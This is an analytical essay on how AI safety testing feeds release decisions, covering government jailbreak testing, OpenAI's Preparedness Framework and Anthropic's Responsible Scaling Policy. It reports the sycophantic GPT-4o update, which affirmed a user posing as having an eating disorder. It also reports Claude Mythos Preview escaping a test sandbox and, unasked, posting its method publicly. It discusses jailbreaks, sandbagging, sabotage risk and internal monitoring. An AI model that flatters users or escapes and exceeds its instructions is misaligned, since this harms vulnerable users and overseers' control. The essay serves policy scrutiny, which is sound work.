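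A bound of 5% is weak reassurance for a model with millions of users, because it allows for 50,000 successes in a million attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would fail all 60 attempts about 94% of the time, but would succeed about 1,000 times in a million. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in 1,000. Sixty failures are still useful for ruling out a model that succeeds often, and a developer might reasonably accept them for a minor harm, but they are poor evidence about a catastrophic one.

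The o1 report has a smaller example of the same kind. o1 failed all ten attempts at a hacking task called "my first pwnie", whereas both versions of Sonnet had succeeded in one attempt out of ten. This difference doesn't establish that o1 was worse at the task, because a model with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

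Both calculations apply only to attempts like the ones the testers made. If all 60 attempts used the same poor prompt, the calculations give no upper limit on how often a better prompt could succeed. A new universal jailbreak can suddenly turn a very low success rate into a high one, and testers could not have predicted this by making more attempts with the old methods.

### Advice without approval

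The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings on Sonnet before its release, including that known jailbreaks worked. Anthropic released the model anyway. Neither technical report mentions any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the tests, although the companies may have made some privately.

Anthropic had a defensible case for releasing the model. The institutes noted that other public models were just as easy to jailbreak, and a jailbreak matters less when the model is worse than experts at most of the relevant work. Someone still had to weigh the weak safeguards against the limited abilities, but the institutes declined to, writing that nobody should take their results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

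The institutes had good reasons to give only advice. The memoranda gave them access and a chance to comment, but no veto. They had examined only a few subjects for a short time, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary. They had also set no pass mark, so an approval would have rested on the personal judgement of a few officials. And because access was voluntary, a company that expected a refusal could have stopped sending its models. This dependence on the companies' goodwill also made the arrangement weak.

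Publishing the findings might have given the advice more force, but the institutes didn't do so until four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. On the day o1 came out, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that both institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their results. Customers deciding that day whether to use o1 therefore couldn't find out what the institutes had found.

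UK AISI tested both models in biology but withheld its findings "at this time", without giving a reason. Both institutes withheld the details of their jailbreaks, using labels such as "Known Attack #1", and UK AISI described only some of its private hacking tasks. Secrecy about methods is easy to justify, because a published jailbreak helps attackers and a published task can end up in the next model's training data. Withholding even a summary of the biology results is harder to justify, because UK AISI could have stated whether the models did better or worse than experts without explaining how to make anything dangerous.

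### CAISI's agreements in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Like the 2024 memoranda, they cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models.

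Developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals distort the scores less. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, where specialists from across the government can take part and use methods they could not share with a company's staff. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

The purpose has also shifted. In 2024 US AISI presented its work as research into safety. CAISI says it aims to understand what AI can do for national security and how American models compare with those of other countries, and to encourage "voluntary product improvements". The agreements still gave CAISI no power to approve or block a release.

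The public has learned less from this larger programme than it did from the two reports of 2024. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. British testing has also depended on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI their models before release, and had dropped the request by October.

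## OpenAI's sign-off process and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The government testers of 2024 gave advice and left companies to decide whether to release their models. OpenAI sets out how it makes that decision in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The policy is about catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack on critical systems. Nine days after the date on the new version, OpenAI began releasing a ChatGPT update that flattered people, a much more ordinary problem, and withdrew it within a week.

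### The risks OpenAI tracks

In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if staff can measure it, the ability could plausibly cause such harm, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people could not have done the same damage with the tools of 2021. Three kinds of ability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

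| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without a person |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
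| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development. Version 2 doesn't describe the Critical safeguards, but it commits OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified them.

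The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how much assurance the High safeguards must provide. That seems fair, since OpenAI calls its examples of safeguards and ways to test them illustrative, and doesn't specify how long a safeguard must withstand expert attackers.

OpenAI also watches five abilities that it considers too poorly understood, or too hard to measure, to track in the same way. They include helping with nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use.

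OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked list in the rewrite. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as the company no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning, and on investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to do part of the work but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its own. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, does cover "harmful manipulation", alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control.

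### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The group considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores, so a score alone doesn't determine its conclusion.

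Staff write a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI's possible safeguards include widening access in steps while monitoring closely for abuse, so a bad test result can lead to a staged release or a delay under the framework.

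The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Members who repeatedly recommend against releases therefore need the leaders they are frustrating to reappoint them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which at least makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly.

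The board of directors is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, so it can stop a release even if the chief executive wants it. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval, so the directors can stop one only if they find out about a problem in time and choose to intervene. OpenAI's earlier directors had trouble with this, even though the company had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft.

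### When a rival takes more risk

If a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also loosen the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

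There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience its customers and protect few people. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards below each other's. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a capable model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases a similar model that stops 20%. OpenAI could then drop to 30% and still meet the requirement, and only its own judgement about the overall risk would stop it from doing so.

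The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it routinely assesses a set of safeguards. OpenAI doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this step, so a competitor's carelessness could make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o had powered ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. In late April 2025 it released another, meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. In a Bloomberg example cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations,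 and it supplied them.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

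The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI combined several sources of scores and for this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so these ratings rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks the new ratings and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

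Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update. Its offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who got it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

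OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease among its experts. It launched the model, citing the reactions of users who had tried it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". It did not name the person or committee who made the decision, or mention any role for the Safety Advisory Group.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a test because it flattered users, and a larger test would only have made the misleading result more precise. The testers were the only group judging the model on something other than whether it pleased users, so there was good reason to give their doubts more weight.

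OpenAI drew much the same lesson and committed to treating hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" stage for some models, in which volunteers would try them and give feedback before launch. The new rule on blocking launches would have allowed someone to stop the April update based on the testers' judgement, but OpenAI still decides how much concern is enough to block a launch.

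### Why the framework did not catch it

The framework applies to new frontier models and to updates with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. The April update changed GPT-4o's personality but gave it no new ability to make weapons, hack or conduct AI research. Even if the Safety Advisory Group had examined the update, the framework's tests would not have measured flattery.

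Among OpenAI's other safety tests, those that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff separately checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. But in April the people at risk were the users themselves, and most of them had asked for nothing improper. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made their work part of the release process.

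Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably have made little difference, even though its removal just before the update looks damning. The Critical threshold in the first version described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which depends on how powerful its arguments are. A test of that ability could easily have missed a sycophantic model, which doesn't need powerful arguments because it agrees with what the person already thinks.

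Scale is the harder problem for OpenAI's approach. If a fault in ChatGPT had gravely injured one in 100,000 weekly users, it would have injured 5,000 people, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has shown that the April update did anything like this. But a framework based on testing for dangerous abilities will not catch a model that does a little damage to each of very many people, especially when the damage builds up slowly and so doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be immediate or irreversible.

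### The dispute over testing time

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some now had less than a week with a new model. One current tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious.

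OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The spokesperson also pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, but that doesn't answer the complaint because it sets no minimum time for testing. Obsolete added that OpenAI had just released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report.

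OpenAI argued for faster testing in the framework, writing that it could now improve models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A computer can run in a day what people once did by hand over weeks, so a shorter test isn't always a worse one. Working out whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the test takes longer, as US AISI and UK AISI found when they had to repair their own tools. On balance, the claim that OpenAI had shortened its testing is credible, since eight people supported it and the company did not give different figures in its reply. It is harder to know how much worse the tests became.

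OpenAI might have avoided the GPT-4o mistake by delaying the release after testers raised doubts, because staff could have used the time to find out what felt wrong and write a test for it. Running the same tests for longer would not have helped, because they did not check for sycophancy.

### The first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to a case closer to its purpose. It had classed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, but the unfinished Astra did well enough in tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, the day after staff reached the conclusion. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. In one expert-led test, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer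 running the browser.

Read strictly, version 2 required OpenAI to halt Astra's development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the missing safeguards. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still only promising that update in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August.

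OpenAI did suspend reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got Astra first, that paying customers would get it within days, and that a small group of trusted testers had the strongest hacking functions.

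### David Robinson's resignation

The people responsible for this process changed while OpenAI was using it. Sandhini Agarwal, whom the company had described in April 2025 as leading the Safety Advisory Group, left in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that separate people now handle the separate risks, but disagree about whether a team still exists.

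David Robinson resigned that autumn after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, which used test results to make the public case for release. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted the rigour of a nuclear power plant and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule.

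He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes the essay via TechCrunch. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI answered that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

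Robinson is right about how the method works, and the GPT-4o update illustrates it. OpenAI released a faulty model to everyone, noticed the fault within three days and restored the old model a day later. That was a tolerable way to learn about flattery, but a bad one for learning that a model can break into other companies' computers, because restoring an earlier version does not undo the break-in. OpenAI's August pause suggests that it accepts this distinction, at least after an incident.

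In November OpenAI also began letting outside groups into the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups.

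## Anthropic's sign-off process, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was showing its internal risk assessments to an outside evaluator about a year before OpenAI took in its first embedded assessors. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, and the ninth version took effect on 8 July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic used the policy to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, which the policy does not cover.

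### Who decides

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff who specialise in each danger write the draft, setting out how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

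The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. McCandlish co-founded the company with Amodei and others.

| Who | Part in the process | Power over a release |
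|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Interprets the policy and approves decisions on development and release | Can refuse approval |
| Chief executive | Judges the Risk Report with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Can refuse approval |
| Board of directors | Receives approved reports and votes on changes to the policy | Must approve a report that leans heavily on comparison with rivals |
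| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives reports and briefings, approves outside reviewers and can demand a review | The same as the board |
| Outside reviewers | Read the private report and publish their criticism | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The Trust and the board normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, but they get a veto when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already create the same danger. A veto is sensible in that case because the argument is easy for a company to accept when judging its own decisions. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives whose decision the veto would check may also decide whether it applies.

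Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research) and its public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. On that timetable, they usually start after the executives have decided. Anthropic intends to move the review earlier but has not committed to doing so.

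In April 2026, the Trust gained its powers to approve reviewers and demand a review, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy. It did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks it should, at the least, ask for one next time.

### What the February 2026 revision removed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The second version, in 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it.

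The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. The plans and recommendations differ greatly for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal it and do catastrophic harm. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish what it finds. Anthropic also stopped listing required safeguards for future levels because it had come to regard such lists as too rigid.

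Anthropic says the change responds to a collective-action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure also gives the public false assurance, so it may be better to withdraw it openly than to break it later.

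Still, the remaining commitments do not cover the hardest case, a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is containing the risk and Anthropic needs time to match them. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic should expect a close race. In April 2026 it added a sentence making explicit that it can still choose to pause, but it could do that without a policy.

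### Claude Opus 4: a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which still tied particular safeguards to particular abilities. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the lower biological threshold, which concerns help with making known weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

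In one of its tests, human participants had to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's system card for the model gives average scores of 25% for people with only the internet, 63% for people who also had Opus 4, and 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day. Scores were therefore about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 and about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4. The trial tested only written plans, so it could not establish whether anyone would have managed the laboratory work.

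Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it, but under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

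The reasoning is sound. Unnecessary safeguards would have blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, but Anthropic could have loosened them later. If it had wrongly left them out, it could not have taken back any help the model gave. The safeguards included classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic released the model to all its customers at once, so the test result changed the conditions of the release but not who could use the model.

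The company also changed its rules as the release approached. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger by the time it was building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

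That may be right, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had improved its analysis or had found that it could not meet the old standard in time.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguard classifiers for eleven months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the disclosure led to a higher retrospective rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating did not rise above "low".

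### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting the flaw.

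An attacker who finds a flaw must also write a program that exploits it. Anthropic tested its models' ability to do this with known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best public model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. UK AISI had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed once. The network had no defenders watching it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an alert security team.

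More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed when Anthropic made the announcement. A general release would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time, and attackers can exploit a flaw faster than defenders can fix it, distribute the fix and persuade everyone to install it.

Anthropic instead gave the model to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with the industry. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces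 of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic had a stronger case for a staged release than OpenAI had with GPT-2. OpenAI feared misuse but could not find anyone attempting it, while Anthropic could count the unrepaired flaws and name the people able to repair them. But Anthropic alone chose who would get a head start, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in software they relied on.

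Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy has thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking, which OpenAI's framework does track. Mowshowitz finds this odd, but accepts that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to meet Anthropic's definition. Without a hacking threshold, Anthropic had no written rule for deciding when wider access to a model like Mythos Preview would become safe, so Amodei and colleagues had to use their judgement when they prepared its successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

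### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before the partners got it. A process that checks models only when they leave the company would have missed this internal use, which has its own dangers. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A model in that position could introduce errors into the tools the company runs on. In its policy, Anthropic also considers the risk that a model might influence how the company trains later models, or tamper with the evidence staff use to judge whether those models are safe.

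For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour test of an early version's alignment before wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. That is enough time to run automated tests but leaves little time to investigate an odd result.

Later tests of a version that staff were already using gave reason for more caution. A researcher asked the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message if it succeeded. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

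In its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes the protections that apply once internal use begins, including monitoring, classifiers that block actions, sandboxes and checks on code changes.

The policy mostly deals with internal use after the fact. If Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Each Risk Report must also review any decisions to use such models internally that earlier reports did not cover, and consider whether those decisions still look reasonable. These rules help outsiders judge Anthropic's record but give them no chance to object before a model is put to use.

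### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Most of the outside scrutiny has come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its methods would not yet withstand a developer trying to game the review.

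In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the accompanying report on sabotage. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review, and METR reviewed that too.

METR's most critical review was of the automated research section in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all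 of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's executives had signed off on a case that did not support its conclusion.

Anthropic published its next report in August. By then, its policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate the company had seen without much help from AI, if automation could plausibly account for much of the change. For example, if larger training runs and better methods each bring a threefold improvement in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July to exclude a case in which AI was greatly speeding up research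 but other factors were slowing it, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

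The public wording was literally accurate, but it hid how close the company was to an important number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The criticism came from an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not get the chance to. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times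 as fast, and they estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

The team's main calculation used a combined score from many benchmarks and gave a figure of 1.9. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's conclusion also rested on other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where the public evidence is weakest.

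The terms of access have varied. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal text. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers who know about it. Under the policy's rules for a full external review, Anthropic could restrict only the disclosure of confidential information.

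Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The essay also estimates how much the staff must be gaining from their internal models. If the computing power used for training grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Suppose that the rate of improvement depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

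rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the current figure at about ten, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had estimated about twelve in informal polls. Both numbers are rough indications of how much a company can gain from an unreleased model.

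In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. That judgement therefore did not establish that any existing model counts as highly capable, which would make a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report compulsory.

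### The measures of November 2026

Later that month Anthropic announced restrictions on internal use and general release. Its chief executive sets them out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), alongside a proposal for legislation. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. To strengthen security and alignment, it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

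The 14-day wait is much longer than the one day Anthropic allowed for checking Mythos Preview. It also applies where Cotra's estimate suggests the gains are largest, since a flawed model cannot help build its successor while staff are still testing it. The pause in general release is harder to assess without a published standard for when the filters are good enough. Anthropic announced the pause three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 to everyone.

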